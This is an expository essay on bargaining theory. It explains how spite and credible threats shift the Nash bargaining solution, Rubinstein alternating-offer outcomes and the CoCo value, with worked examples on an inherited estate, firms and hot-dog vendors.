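# How spite moves disagreement points and makes threats credible in bargaining

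## Disagreement points, threats and spite: the basic terms

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement when any of them can refuse it. Wage talks, divorce settlements and treaties all have this structure. The standard models assume that each party cares only about what it receives. A spiteful party also counts the other side's losses as gains of its own, so it will sometimes accept a loss to do harm. When spite is added to these models, the spiteful party usually gets a larger share than a selfish party would in the same position.

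### A pie of 100

Suppose two siblings, party 1 and party 2, inherit an estate worth 100. Each takes an agreed share if they can settle on a division; otherwise, a lawsuit costs them 60 in total and leaves each with 20. The amounts they end up with, x1 and x2, are their *material payoffs*, which are money here but could also be territory or influence. Their payoffs if talks fail, (20, 20), are the *disagreement point* (d1, d2). The siblings are bargaining over the *surplus*, D, which is the 100 − 20 − 20 = 60 that an agreement saves in legal costs.

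A *utility* function describes what each party wants by giving every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It also covers risky prospects. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950), from which the modern theory descends, gives the example of a Mr. Smith who will get either a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin. The utility of that prospect is the average of the utilities of the two cars. A person's preferences over such gambles fix the function except for its zero and its unit, as with temperature scales, so the claim that one sibling enjoys a deal twice as much as the other has no meaning within the theory. For a selfish party that values every extra unit of money equally, utility can be set equal to the material payoff, u1 = x1.

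The siblings could agree to take 40 each and burn the remaining 20, but both would do better with 50 each. An agreement is *efficient* if no alternative would make one party better off without hurting the other. The efficient agreements form the *efficient frontier*, which for two selfish parties is the line x1 + x2 = 100.

Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a deal needs everyone's consent, while any one party can cause disagreement alone. Neither sibling will therefore accept less than 20. This condition and efficiency together still allow a wide range of splits, including 21:79 and 79:21.

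### Nash's solution

Nash narrowed this range to a single point. He assumed two highly rational parties, equal in bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences, and then asked what conditions a reasonable outcome should meet. In their modern form there are four:

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on one agreement when another would leave someone better off and nobody worse off.
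- Symmetry: if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, makes no difference to the actual agreement. (Nash treated this as part of the theory of utility and did not list it separately.)
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set of options, they still choose it after some of the other options disappear.

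Nash proved that exactly one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' utility gains over disagreement, and this agreement is the *Nash bargaining solution*.

The proof starts at the point where the product of the gains is largest and chooses each party's units so that both gains there equal 1. No available pair of gains can add up to more than 2, because otherwise some mixture of that pair with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set of options therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where gains sum to 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the solution for that larger set to be (1, 1). Independence of irrelevant alternatives then implies that (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set.

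That last condition is the contested one, and Kıbrıs recounts how other theorists have replaced it and arrived at different rules. The dispute hardly matters when selfish parties divide money. Their possible gains form a symmetric triangle, so efficiency and symmetry alone determine the split.

Nash meant his bargaining solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers will do, but other theorists use it as a recommendation, of the kind an arbitrator might make. When bargainers are spiteful, the solution could easily be a good prediction but a bad recommendation.

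In the siblings' case, if party 1 gets x1, party 2 gets 100 − x1, and the product of their gains is (x1 − 20)(80 − x1). The product is largest at x1 = 50, halfway between 20 and 80, where each sibling gains 30 and the product is 900. A 60:40 split would give only 40 × 20 = 800. The selfish baseline is therefore 50:50.

Suppose instead that party 1 has a better lawyer and would get 40 from the lawsuit, while party 2 would still get 20. The product becomes (x1 − 40)(80 − x1), which is largest at x1 = 60, so the split is 60:40. The lawsuit never happens in either case, but the change in its expected result moves 10 from party 2 to party 1.

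In general, each selfish party gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

x1 = d1 + D/2 = 50 + (d1 − d2)/2

The split depends only on the difference between the disagreement payoffs, so it is still 50:50 if the lawsuit would leave both siblings with nothing. Party 1 can increase its share from 50 to 60 either by raising its own disagreement payoff from 20 to 40 or by lowering party 2's from 20 to 0. Even a party with no ill will can therefore get a better deal by making failure worse for the other side.

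Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither party can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, so neither can change the disagreement point. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the theory to situations in which the parties make threats and choose the disagreement point themselves.

### What counts as spite

Nothing in Nash's conditions requires the parties to be selfish. A spiteful party 1 has the utility function

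u1 = x1 − s1·x2

where s1 is its *spite weight*, the value it puts on each unit that party 2 loses. With s1 = 0.5, party 1 would pay up to 50 cents to destroy a dollar of party 2's money. At a 50:50 split its utility is 50 − 25 = 25. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, a survey of economic models in which people care about each other's payoffs, likewise treats spite as a constant negative weight on what the other person gets.

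The Nash solution treats this utility like any other. It treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same possible utilities and the same disagreement point, however different they are in substance. Theorists call this feature *welfarism*, and critics object to it. One possible reason is that the solution counts Party 1's spiteful wish to see its sibling poorer in the same way as a wish to pay the rent.

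In everyday speech "spite" runs together with several other motives that bargain differently. Envy is the closest. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy*, define it as distress at a rival's having some good that one lacks oneself. It is about being behind, and it tends to fade once the rival loses the advantage. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, give a utility function that makes the contrast exact:

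u1 = x1 − α·max(x2 − x1, 0) − β·max(x1 − x2, 0)

The α term applies when party 1 is behind and the β term when it is ahead. A purely envious party has a positive α and a β of zero, so it doesn't care what the other side has unless it is behind. A constant spite weight corresponds to a positive α with β = −α, so the spiteful party keeps enjoying the other's losses however far ahead it gets. Fehr and Schmidt believed that people with a negative β exist, but left them out of the model because such people have almost no influence on the outcomes of the experiments they wanted to explain.

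Envy and spite are harder to tell apart from behaviour than from their formulas. In the *ultimatum game*, a standard experiment, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. With 100 on the table, a responder with a spite weight of 0.5 refuses any offer below 33⅓, and so does a purely envious responder with α = 1. The two behave differently only when they are ahead. If each has 60 against the other player's 40 and can pay 1 to destroy 10 of the other player's money, only the spiteful one does so.

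Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, review experiments that do look at both situations and report a single "envy/spite" type. It makes up about 8 to 14% of people in broad population samples and 2 to 10% of students. This type includes people who object only to being behind, so these figures are an upper bound, probably a loose one, on how common constant spite is.

Retribution differs from spite more fundamentally because it depends on what the other party has done. Sobel gives the example of Paul, an executive who loses his job after more than ten years, destroys vital documents on his last day and keeps sabotaging his former company's files until someone catches him six months later. If Paul wants retribution, it matters whether his boss, Marsha, had any choice about firing him and how well she treated him beforehand. If he is simply spiteful, neither matters, because he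 wanted to harm her all along and only the fear of losing his job held him back.

Definitions of spite vary. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton count vengefulness as a form of spite. The constant weight s1 is a narrower notion, but it lets one work out a bargain without knowing who wronged whom.

Paul might also have no feelings about Marsha. Perhaps he hopes she will pay him to stop, or wants future employers to expect harm if they fire him. The harm is then leverage, a means to a material end, and Sobel points out that it should leave different evidence. Paul may well need people to know that he did it, and he has less reason to do it if he is close to retirement. Schelling gave the classic account of leverage in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". He argued that inflicting pain gains nothing directly,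 so unless the motive is sport or revenge, its only purpose can be to influence what someone does.

Schelling also saw that the method fails when the parties are too malicious. If each side's greatest delight were the other's pain, they would just go on hurting each other and have nothing to negotiate about. The utility function gives the same result when both spite weights equal 1. Then u1 = x1 − x2 and u2 = x2 − x1, so any gain for one party is an equal loss for the other, and no agreement can improve on disagreement for both. With a weight of 0.5 on one side and zero on the other, there is still plenty of room for both to gain from an agreement.

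### Two separate effects

Spite changes party 1's position in two ways, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One is that failure hurts a spiteful party less. If talks collapse when a 50:50 deal was available, a selfish party 1 loses 30. With a spite weight of 0.5, its utility falls from 25 to 20 − 10 = 10, a loss of only 15, because its sibling's loss of 30 partly offsets its own. Envy doesn't reduce the loss here, since the siblings are level both before and after. Macé and colleagues describe the same mechanism in conflicts generally, where a spiteful agent minds the destruction of both sides' resources less and finds winning more rewarding. Party 1 doesn't have to do or threaten anything to get this effect. The disagreement point stays at (20, 20), and only party 1's feelings about it differ.

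The other effect is that carrying out a harmful threat hurts a spiteful party less. Suppose that after talks fail, party 1 could take a further step that lowers its own payoff by 10 and party 2's by 15. A selfish party 1 would count this as a loss of 10, while the spiteful party 1 would count it as a loss of 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5. This effect requires that party 1 can actually do damage, and it works by changing the disagreement point itself, here from (20, 20) to (10, 5).

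The two effects also call for different remedies. An enforceable ban on threats would remove the threats that spite makes credible, but a spiteful party would still mind a failure to agree less than it would without spite.

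## How spite changes the split when the disagreement point is fixed

Even if party 1 makes no threats and the disagreement point stays at (20, 20), a spite weight of 0.5 moves the Nash split from 50:50 to 60:40, because it raises the lowest offer party 1 would accept.

### The break-even share

A selfish party 1 accepts anything above 20. A spiteful one also looks at what its sibling gets in each case. If talks fail, its utility is d1 − s1·d2. If it agrees to a share x1, its sibling gets 100 − x1, so its utility is x1 − s1(100 − x1). The *break-even share*, b1, is the share at which the two are equal:

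b1 − s1(100 − b1) = d1 − s1·d2

Collecting the terms in b1 gives b1(1 + s1) = d1 + s1(100 − d2). Since 100 − d2 is the same as d1 + D, the right-hand side equals d1(1 + s1) + s1·D. Dividing by 1 + s1 leaves

b1 = d1 + D·s1/(1 + s1)

Party 1 therefore insists on its disagreement payoff plus a fraction of the surplus. With s1 = 0.5, that fraction is a third, so the least it will accept is b1 = 20 + 60/3 = 40. At a 40:60 split, its utility is 40 − 30 = 10, the same as after a lawsuit. It would turn down 39, giving up 19 in money, because its sibling would lose 41.

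Bolle and Otto, in *Role-dependent Social Preferences* (2016), call this quantity the "psychological outside option". They write utility with an altruism parameter a, so that party i values its own payoff plus a_i times the other's, and a negative a is spite. For a pie of size 1 and monetary outside options v_i and v_k, their formula is

(v_i − a_i(1 − v_k))/(1 − a_i)

Replacing a with −s and scaling the pie to 100 turns this into (d1 + s1(100 − d2))/(1 + s1), the break-even share before the last simplification. Bolle and Otto point out that spite protects a party from very unfavourable deals, provided the other side knows about it.

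### The Nash split

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two utility gains over disagreement. Party 1's gain from a share x1 is (1 + s1)(x1 − b1), because each unit that moves across the table is worth 1 to it as income and a further s1 as its sibling's loss. Party 2's gain is (1 + s2)(100 − b2 − x1). The factors 1 + s1 and 1 + s2 multiply the whole product without changing where it peaks, so they drop out. The peak lies halfway between the least that party 1 will take, b1, and the most that party 2 will let it have, 100 − b2:

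x1 = (100 + b1 − b2)/2

For the siblings this is (100 + 40 − 20)/2 = 60. At a 60:40 split, party 1's utility is 40, which is 30 more than after a lawsuit, and party 2 gains 20, so the product of their gains is 600. At 50:50 the gains would be 15 and 30, and the product would be 450.

The spiteful party's advantage comes entirely from b1. Spite also makes it care more about each unit, but that extra intensity drops out of the calculation. A spite weight of 0.5 has the same effect on the bargain as hiring a lawyer who could win party 1 a payoff of 40 in court, although a spiteful party 1 without that lawyer would still get only 20 if the case went ahead.

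With a selfish party 2, the results for different spite weights are:

| Spite weight s1 | Break-even share b1 | Party 1 gets | Party 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 30 |

Spite has diminishing returns. Party 1 gains 10 units when its spite rises from 0 to 0.5, but only 5 when it rises from 1 to 2. However spiteful party 1 becomes, b1 stays below 80, so a selfish sibling always gets more than the 20 it could have from the lawsuit, and in this model spite on one side alone never prevents a deal.

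With spite, the split also depends on the size of the surplus. Two selfish siblings split the estate equally whether the lawsuit would leave them with 20 each or with nothing. If party 1 has a spite weight of 0.5 and the lawsuit would leave both with nothing, b1 is 33⅓ and party 1 gets 66⅔. If the lawsuit would leave them with 40 each, party 1 gets only 53⅓. A spiteful party therefore benefits when failing to agree costs both sides more by the same amount.

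Tang and Xu (2025), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games with delta-Rationality*, solve the case where two players divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each player's payoff mixes a "rational" part, its own money, with a "distortion" part, its own money minus the other player's. The weight on the distortion is s, and their solution matches the formula above with both disagreement payoffs at zero. As they describe it, the "less rational" player gets more money.

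### Spite on both sides

If party 2 also has a spite weight of 0.5, its break-even share is also 40, and the split goes back to 50:50. Equal spite leaves the split unchanged even when the disagreement payoffs differ. For instance, if party 1 has the better lawyer, two selfish siblings split 60:40, and so do two equally spiteful ones.

The siblings do lose room to manoeuvre. When both are selfish, any split that gives party 1 between 20 and 80 beats the lawsuit for both of them. When both have a weight of 0.5, only splits between 40 and 60 do. In general, the width of this range is

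100 − b1 − b2 = D(1 − s1·s2)/((1 + s1)(1 + s2))

and it shrinks to nothing when s1·s2 reaches 1. There is a quick way to see why the product matters. Suppose a deal would give party 1 an amount g1 more than the lawsuit, and party 2 an amount g2 more. Party 1 prefers the deal only if g1 is greater than s1·g2, and party 2 only if g2 is greater than s2·g1. Together these require g1 to be greater than s1·s2·g1, which is impossible if s1·s2 is 1 or more.

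With weights of 2 and 0.5, the siblings' break-even shares are 60 and 40, so the only split left is 60:40, and both would be just as happy in court. With weights of 2 and 1, they need 60 and 50, which is more than the whole estate.

This condition doesn't depend on the surplus D. A larger estate or a more ruinous lawsuit would not help, because the loss each party feels from the other's gain grows in proportion to its own gain. If the product of the two spite weights is slightly below 1, a deal is still possible, but the range of acceptable splits is narrow. With weights of 3 and 0.3 and a surplus of 60, that range is about 1.2 units wide, so a small misjudgement by either side would be enough to miss it.

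In Tang and Xu's model, cooperation ends only if both players have a spite weight of 1, the maximum. The paper mistakenly states that it ends if either player becomes totally "irrational", meaning that player's weight is 1. But its own formula gives a 75:25 split when one weight is 1 and the other is 0.

They also reproduce a Chinese founder's account of how his AI start-up collapsed. After a dispute over new funding, an investor with 20% of the shares proposed to take 80% of the company for one yuan. Two other shareholders voted with the founder for liquidation, which was enough to pass it. Later talks about transferring the assets failed, and the founder filed for bankruptcy in October 2024. Everyone lost money. The founder wondered whether the investor had opposed whatever he supported. The account is weak evidence that spite destroyed the deal, because it comes from only one side and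 an ordinary grab for control could explain most of it.

### When the parties take turns

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the standard model of haggling, describes the offers that Nash's solution leaves out. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by a discount factor δ, which is below 1 and closer to 1 for more patient parties. Two equally patient selfish parties agree at once, and the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.53 when δ = 0.9.

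Guha (2016), in *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, adds a party that gains an amount κ in every round in which the other party gets no share, whether or not it gets anything itself. Suppose party 1 is malicious in this sense and a selfish party 2 makes the first offer. Call the share that party 2 keeps when it proposes p, and the share that party 1 keeps when it proposes q. If party 1 refuses an offer, it enjoys κ now and gets q a round later, so party 2 has to offer it at least κ + δq. If party 2 refuses, it only has δp to look forward to. Each proposer offers just enough for the other to accept:

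1 − p = κ + δq

1 − q = δp

Solving these gives party 2, the selfish proposer, a share of

p = (1 − δ − κ)/(1 − δ²)

and leaves (δ(1 − δ) + κ)/(1 − δ²) for party 1. With δ = 0.9 and κ = 0.05, party 2's share falls from about 0.53 to 0.26. Much less malice would be enough to cancel the advantage of going first. Party 1 gets more than half whenever κ is above (1 − δ)²/2, which here is only 0.005.

The solution requires κ to be below 1 − δ. A malicious party that refuses every offer collects κ in each round, a stream worth κ/(1 − δ). If κ equalled 1 − δ, refusing forever would be worth as much as the whole pie, so no offer could be better for that party.

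The value of perpetual refusal, b1 = κ/(1 − δ), is a break-even share. In Guha's example it is 0.05/0.1, or half the pie. Party 1's share as the responder is (δ + b1)/(1 + δ). As δ approaches 1 with b1 held fixed, this share approaches (1 + b1)/2, which is the Nash split for a pie of size 1 and a selfish opponent. A spite weight of 1 also produces a break-even share of half the pie when failure leaves both parties with nothing. The Nash solution then gives party 1 a share of 0.75, compared with about 0.74 in Guha's example.

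The two models diverge when κ stays fixed while the parties become more patient. The value of refusing forever then grows without limit. Guha (2018), in the journal version of *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, notes that infinitely patient malicious players would not take part in the bargaining, whereas players whose spite depends on the other's share can still reach a deal. Which model fits better depends on what the spiteful party enjoys. A sibling who enjoys every month the other goes without the inheritance is closer to Guha's malicious player, while one who minds only how much the other finally gets is closer to the linear model.

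Oddly, in Guha's main version of the model, party 1 gains nothing from its malice in the round when the parties agree, even if party 2 gets only a tiny share. In an alternative version, party 1 also gains from malice in proportion to the share it takes. This replaces κ with κ/(1 + κ) in the formula for the shares and raises party 2's share only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.28.

When both parties are malicious, with parameters κ and μ, the condition for a deal is that κ + μ is below 1 − δ. Dividing by 1 − δ, this means the two break-even shares must add up to less than the whole pie, the same requirement as s1·s2 below 1 in the linear model. Equal malice brings the agreed shares closer together. If both parameters are 0.04, the first proposer gets about 0.505.

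*Malice and patience in Rubinstein bargaining* (Guha, 2019) finds that beyond the limit, two highly malicious and highly patient players never agree, even if they know that the pie will disappear on a certain date. Adding fines for failing to agree leads some pairs to settle, but only at the deadline, and no feasible one-time fine gets infinitely patient players to settle.

### Why envy does less

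Envy can gain a party less than spite does, even though an envious party also turns down low offers. Kohler (2012), in *Envy can promote more equal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, puts envious players into Rubinstein's model, using the α term of Fehr and Schmidt's utility function but not the β term. If the players are equally patient, the first proposer gets at least half, however envious the responder is.

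For a selfish proposer and an envious responder, Kohler's general formula reduces to

(1 + α − δ)/(1 + 2α − δ²)

With δ = 0.9 and α = 1, the proposer's share falls from about 0.53 to 0.50, and it approaches exactly 0.5 as α grows. Malice of 0.05 cut the same proposer's share to 0.26.

This is because envy, unlike spite, disappears once the responder gets half. Beyond that point, an envious responder cares only about its own share, as a selfish party does, and loses by waiting. A spiteful responder still gains from each round in which the other party gets nothing, as Guha stresses in comparing the two models.

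Envy doesn't always make the division more equal, though. Kohler finds that a first proposer who is much more envious than the responder gets more than a selfish proposer would. With α = 1 for the proposer, a selfish responder and δ = 0.9, the proposer's share is about 0.55. The proposer feels no envy at that split, but it would have refused a poor counter-offer, and the responder has to take that into account.

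The siblings' estate shows the difference even without any haggling. If party 1 is purely envious with α = 1, its break-even share is 40, the same as for a spite weight of 0.5, but the Nash solution stays at 50:50. Envy triples the value of each extra unit to party 1 while it is behind, but has no effect once the shares are equal, so the product of the gains rises until the split reaches 50:50 and then falls. The rule (100 + b1 − b2)/2 therefore works only if a party values the other's losses at the same rate at every split, and knowing the worst offer someone would accept is not enough to predict the bargain.

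### Where the advantage runs out

Neither sibling can bargain with anyone else, which helps the spiteful one. Suppose instead that party 2 could choose between party 1 and a selfish party 3, with the same pie and the same disagreement payoffs in either case. Party 2 would expect 40 from a deal with party 1 and 50 from one with party 3, so it would choose party 3, and party 1's spite would leave party 1 without a deal. Kohler reports that in Montero's 2008 model of competition for bargaining partners, where the choice of partner is irrevocable, neither altruism nor spite is clearly beneficial. Kohler also cites earlier work by Montero on bargaining that doesn't need everyone's consent. In that setting, inequality aversion can make the division inside a coalition less equal, because responders may accept a smaller share to avoid being left out.

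The linear model also assumes that a party's spite weight doesn't depend on how the other party behaves. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, relax this within Rubinstein's model by letting each player's attitude depend on how it feels the other is treating it. A player's share still rises with its own overall spite and falls with its opponent's. Warming towards the opponent raises a player's share if that player is by nature the more altruistic of the two, and lowers it otherwise. They prove that their equilibrium is unique only among those with immediate agreement and strategies that stay the same from round to round.

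Bolle and Otto doubt that people carry a fixed weight from one negotiation to the next. They suggest that bargainers adopt whatever preferences make their outside options look more valuable, until the risk of losing the deal becomes too great. They fit laboratory results better with weights that depend on whether a party has the stronger or weaker position. If they are right, a spite weight measured in one dispute could be a poor guide to the next, even between the same two people.

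Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that both sides know the weights. In Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998), utility is linear in both players' money, as it is here, but each player's weight on the other's income is private and depends partly on what that player believes about the other's weight. When weights are private, spite can easily backfire. If party 2 thinks its sibling is selfish, it will see a final offer of 35 as generous, since party 1 would get only 20 in court. But party 1's spite makes it refuse anything below 40, so they spend 60 on a lawsuit when any split giving party 1 between 40 and 80 would have left both better off.

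## How threats set the disagreement point, and what spite adds

If the siblings fail to agree, the lawsuit leaves each with 20, and so far neither has been able to change that. Suppose party 1 could also bring a second suit, over the family house, which would cost it 8 in fees and its sibling 20. Party 1 would only lose money by filing it. But party 1 can get a better deal by binding itself, before the talks begin, to sue if they fail, because this moves the disagreement point from (20, 20) to (12, 0).

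### Nash's threat game

Nash turned this manoeuvre into a model in 1953. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, set it out in two stages:

1. Each party independently commits to a threat, an action it will take if there is no agreement. The threat can be a lottery over several actions. The two threats together determine what each party would get on average if talks failed, and those payoffs are the disagreement point.
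2. The parties receive the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point.

Both parties anticipate stage 2, so each picks its threat for the effect it will have on the final split. They then reach an agreement, and neither carries out its threat.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes a definition by Harsanyi and Selten, under which threats are variable only if each party can choose among several ways of retaliating and can commit itself to the one it chooses. Party 1 could commit itself by signing a contract that it cannot cancel with a lawyer who will file the second suit if the talks fail. Whether it would still sue without such a contract is a separate question. Nash also assumed that the parties can enforce their agreement, so party 1 cannot take the better deal and then sue anyway.

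For stage 2, Nash reached the same answer in two ways. One uses axioms, as in 1950, and the other models the negotiation itself. Each party demands a payoff. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for, and otherwise the threats take effect. This game has far too many equilibria. With a disagreement point of (12, 0), the siblings could demand 56 and 44, or 90 and 10, and neither would want to change their demand, since asking for more would wreck the deal and asking for less would give money away. According to Abreu and Pearce, Nash solved this problem by slightly perturbing the set of feasible payoffs, so that nobody knows exactly where the limit lies. As the perturbation shrinks to zero, the only remaining outcome is the one that maximises the product of the gains.

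### Why the threats have a determinate value

Games between two parties often have several equilibria with different payoffs, and theory can't predict which one the parties will reach. The choice of threats avoids this problem. Both siblings want to settle, and whatever they threaten, they will settle on the efficient frontier. There, one can gain only if the other loses, so the threats affect only how much each gets. Game theorists call such a game *strictly competitive*. Nash proved that it always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs. The equilibria are also interchangeable, so party 1 doesn't need to guess which one its sibling has in mind.

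The calculation is simplest when payoffs are *transferable*, meaning that the parties can pay each other in something, usually money, that both value at a constant rate. Two selfish siblings then split the estate according to x1 = 50 + (d1 − d2)/2. Party 1 wants to make d1 − d2 as large as possible, and party 2 wants to make it as small as possible. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give the general version. If T is the largest total the parties can produce together, party 1 gets

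T/2 + δ/2

and party 2 gets T/2 − δ/2, where δ is the value of the contest over d1 − d2. Von Neumann's minmax theorem guarantees that this value exists. Party 1 has a threat that makes the difference at least δ whatever party 2 does, and party 2 has one that makes it at most δ.

A selfish party therefore chooses its threats as if it had a spite weight of 1. It has no direct interest in its sibling's money, but when it compares threats, it gives each unit the sibling would lose the same weight as a unit of its own.

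In a small example from Kohlberg and Neyman, this changes the result considerably. Player 1 chooses Up or Down, and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Up gives the players (1, 5) if player 2 chooses Left and (2, 4) if player 2 chooses Right, while Down gives both of them nothing. If they can't make deals, player 1 chooses Up, player 2 chooses Left, and Down doesn't affect the result. If they can, player 1 threatens to play Down. This makes the difference in payoffs 0 instead of −4, so δ is 0 and the players divide the maximum total of 6 equally. The threat raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 3.

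How much a ruinous threat would hurt the player making it still affects the division. In a variant where Down gives player 1 a payoff of −1 if player 2 chooses Left, the value of the contest falls to −1 and player 1's share falls from 3 to 2.5. An older method, going back to von Neumann and Morgenstern and to Shapley, gives player 1 a share of 3.5 in both versions. It starts from what each player can guarantee alone, which is 1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. But player 1 must play Up to guarantee its own 1 and Down to hold player 2 to 0, so the method is based on player 1 doing both at once.

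Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate how odd the results can be with an example of two firms that want to collude. As a monopolist, the low-cost firm would make a profit of 16 and the high-cost firm only 9. The older method splits the joint profit of 16 equally, because either firm could flood the market and leave the other with nothing. But flooding the market is more expensive for the high-cost firm. Counting that expense gives the low-cost firm 11.5 and the high-cost firm 4.5.

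Sometimes the best threat is to act at random. In another of their examples, firm 1 makes an add-on for firm 2's product and earns money only if both firms choose the same one of two technologies. With full cooperation, firm 1 can expect to earn 2, and firm 2 earns nothing either way. Firm 2 can't do much damage by threatening to use a particular technology, because firm 1 would match it. If firm 2 threatens to choose by coin toss, firm 1 can expect to earn only 1. To avoid that loss, firm 1 pays firm 2 a fee of 0.5, half of what it would lose.

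### What a threat is worth to a selfish party

Suppose party 1 has a threat that would cost it c and cost party 2 h. It lowers d1 by c and d2 by h, so the difference d1 − d2 rises by h − c. Half of this goes into the split:

change in x1 = (h − c)/2

A threat improves a party's settlement if carrying it out would hurt the other party more than the party making it. The second suit costs 8 and does 20 in harm, so threatening it raises a selfish party 1's payoff from 50 to 56. If bargaining broke down, party 1 would be left with 12 instead of 20, but its sibling would be left with nothing.

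If both siblings can bring such a suit, a breakdown leaves each with 20 − 8 − 20 = −8, and the split goes back to 50:50. Neither gains, but failure to agree would now destroy 116 instead of 60. Party 1 still has reason to keep its threat, because its share would drop to 44 if it gave up the threat while its sibling kept one.

A party that can harm another without losing anything itself gets a payment equal to half the harm it could do. Kohlberg and Neyman apply this to bribery. If a project would earn a developer 10 and an official can refuse the licence without losing anything, the official gets 5. If nine developers with equally profitable projects compete for one licence, the official gets 9 of the 10, because the official can turn any developer away and deal with another.

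Threats are worth much less when someone else can undo them. In a related example, a regulator who can approve or block the projects of a very large number of developers as a group gets about a quarter of what the projects produce. Two regulators together get about 42% if both must approve, but only about 8% if either one's approval is enough.

### The CoCo value and the $500 payment

Kalai and Kalai reach the same split by dividing the original game into two simpler ones. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 40 customers a day and a beach with 100. Vendor 1 makes $1 on each sale and vendor 2 makes $2. If they go to the same place, they share its customers equally. Their daily profits in dollars, with vendor 1's first, are:

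| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

In the cooperative game, each vendor gets half of the total in each cell. Their interests are identical, so they would choose the cell with 240 and get 120 each. In the competitive game, each gets half of the difference between its own profit and the other's, so one vendor's gain is the other's loss. Both choose the beach, which gives −25 to vendor 1 and +25 to vendor 2. In every cell, the payoffs of the two games add up to the original payoffs. Adding the two solutions gives 95 for vendor 1 and 145 for vendor 2, which Kalai and Kalai call the cooperative-competitive value, or *CoCo value*.

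In practice, vendor 1 goes to the airport and earns 40, vendor 2 has the beach to itself and earns 200, and vendor 2 pays vendor 1 a daily fee of 55. Nash's model gives the same answer. If both threaten to go to the beach, the disagreement point is (50, 100), and agreement adds 90, which the vendors split equally. Kalai and Kalai show that the main solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Raiffa and Selten, coincide for two parties with transferable payoffs.

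They also prove that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets six conditions. Most of these are unremarkable, such as the conditions that the parties should produce the largest possible total and that a fixed payment to one party before the game should simply add to what that party gets. Another is that having an extra option never leaves a party worse off. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai defend this condition from an arbitrator's point of view. A party that might lose by revealing an option would have a reason to hide it, and that option could be one that increases the total.

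The extra option may also be purely destructive. The vendors' threats are fairly harmless, because each would go to the beach anyway if there were no deal. But suppose vendor 1 finds a way to drive off every customer wherever vendor 2 sets up, though doing so means selling nothing itself. Both would then earn nothing, and a difference of zero is better for vendor 1 than one of −50. The CoCo value becomes 120 each, so vendor 1 gains $25 a day without ever carrying out the threat.

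The pseudonymous writer Diffractor gives an example in dollars in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. If a party acquires an option that it doesn't care about but that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid, it should be able to demand $500 for not using it. This is the formula (h − c)/2 with a harm of 1,000 and a cost of zero. Diffractor points out that if everyone expects to divide gains by the CoCo value, everyone has an incentive to invent nastier ways of hurting opponents, purely for their effect on negotiations.

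### Would bargainers really settle on these terms?

Kalai and Kalai intend the CoCo value mostly for arbitrators, and they say they are not trying to describe how people behave. They note that if parties can make whatever commitments and payments they like, a very large number of outcomes can be equilibria, and the CoCo value is one natural choice among them. They limit it to parties who can make binding agreements and side payments and who don't mind risk.

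Abreu and Pearce give the best reason to treat the threat solution as a prediction. In their model, two parties receive payoffs from their actions while the dispute lasts, and can end it at any time by signing a contract. Without further assumptions, almost any efficient division could be an equilibrium. They add a small chance that each party is a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan, such as making the same demand forever. An ordinary party can pretend to be stubborn, and if both do, each waits for the other to give in.

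For example, the siblings' estate might be a business that pays 100 a year. During the dispute, party 1 does all the damage it can, which leaves party 1 with 12 a year and party 2 with 0. If party 1 insists on 56, party 2 could have 44 by giving in, so each year of waiting costs party 2 44. If party 2 insists on 50, party 1 could have 50 by giving in, so each year of waiting costs party 1 only 50 − 12 = 38. Waiting costs party 2 more than party 1 whenever party 2 demands more than 44.

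In equilibrium, each party gives in at a rate that makes it just worthwhile for the other to hold out. Since party 2 loses more by waiting, party 1 must give in at a faster rate. An ordinary party 1 is therefore more likely to have given in by now, so its continued refusal is stronger evidence that it is truly stubborn, and its reputation for stubbornness grows faster than party 2's. Party 2 can make up the difference only by conceding at the very start with some probability, which approaches 1 as stubborn types become rarer.

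Party 1 can thus secure very nearly 56, and by the same argument party 2 can secure very nearly 44. A party in this position should hurt its opponent without hurting itself too much, just as it would when choosing a threat in Nash's model. Abreu and Pearce prove the result even for stubborn types that change their demands and react to the other side, but they need to assume that each side's possible types include one that makes exactly Nash's demand and carries out exactly Nash's threat while it waits.

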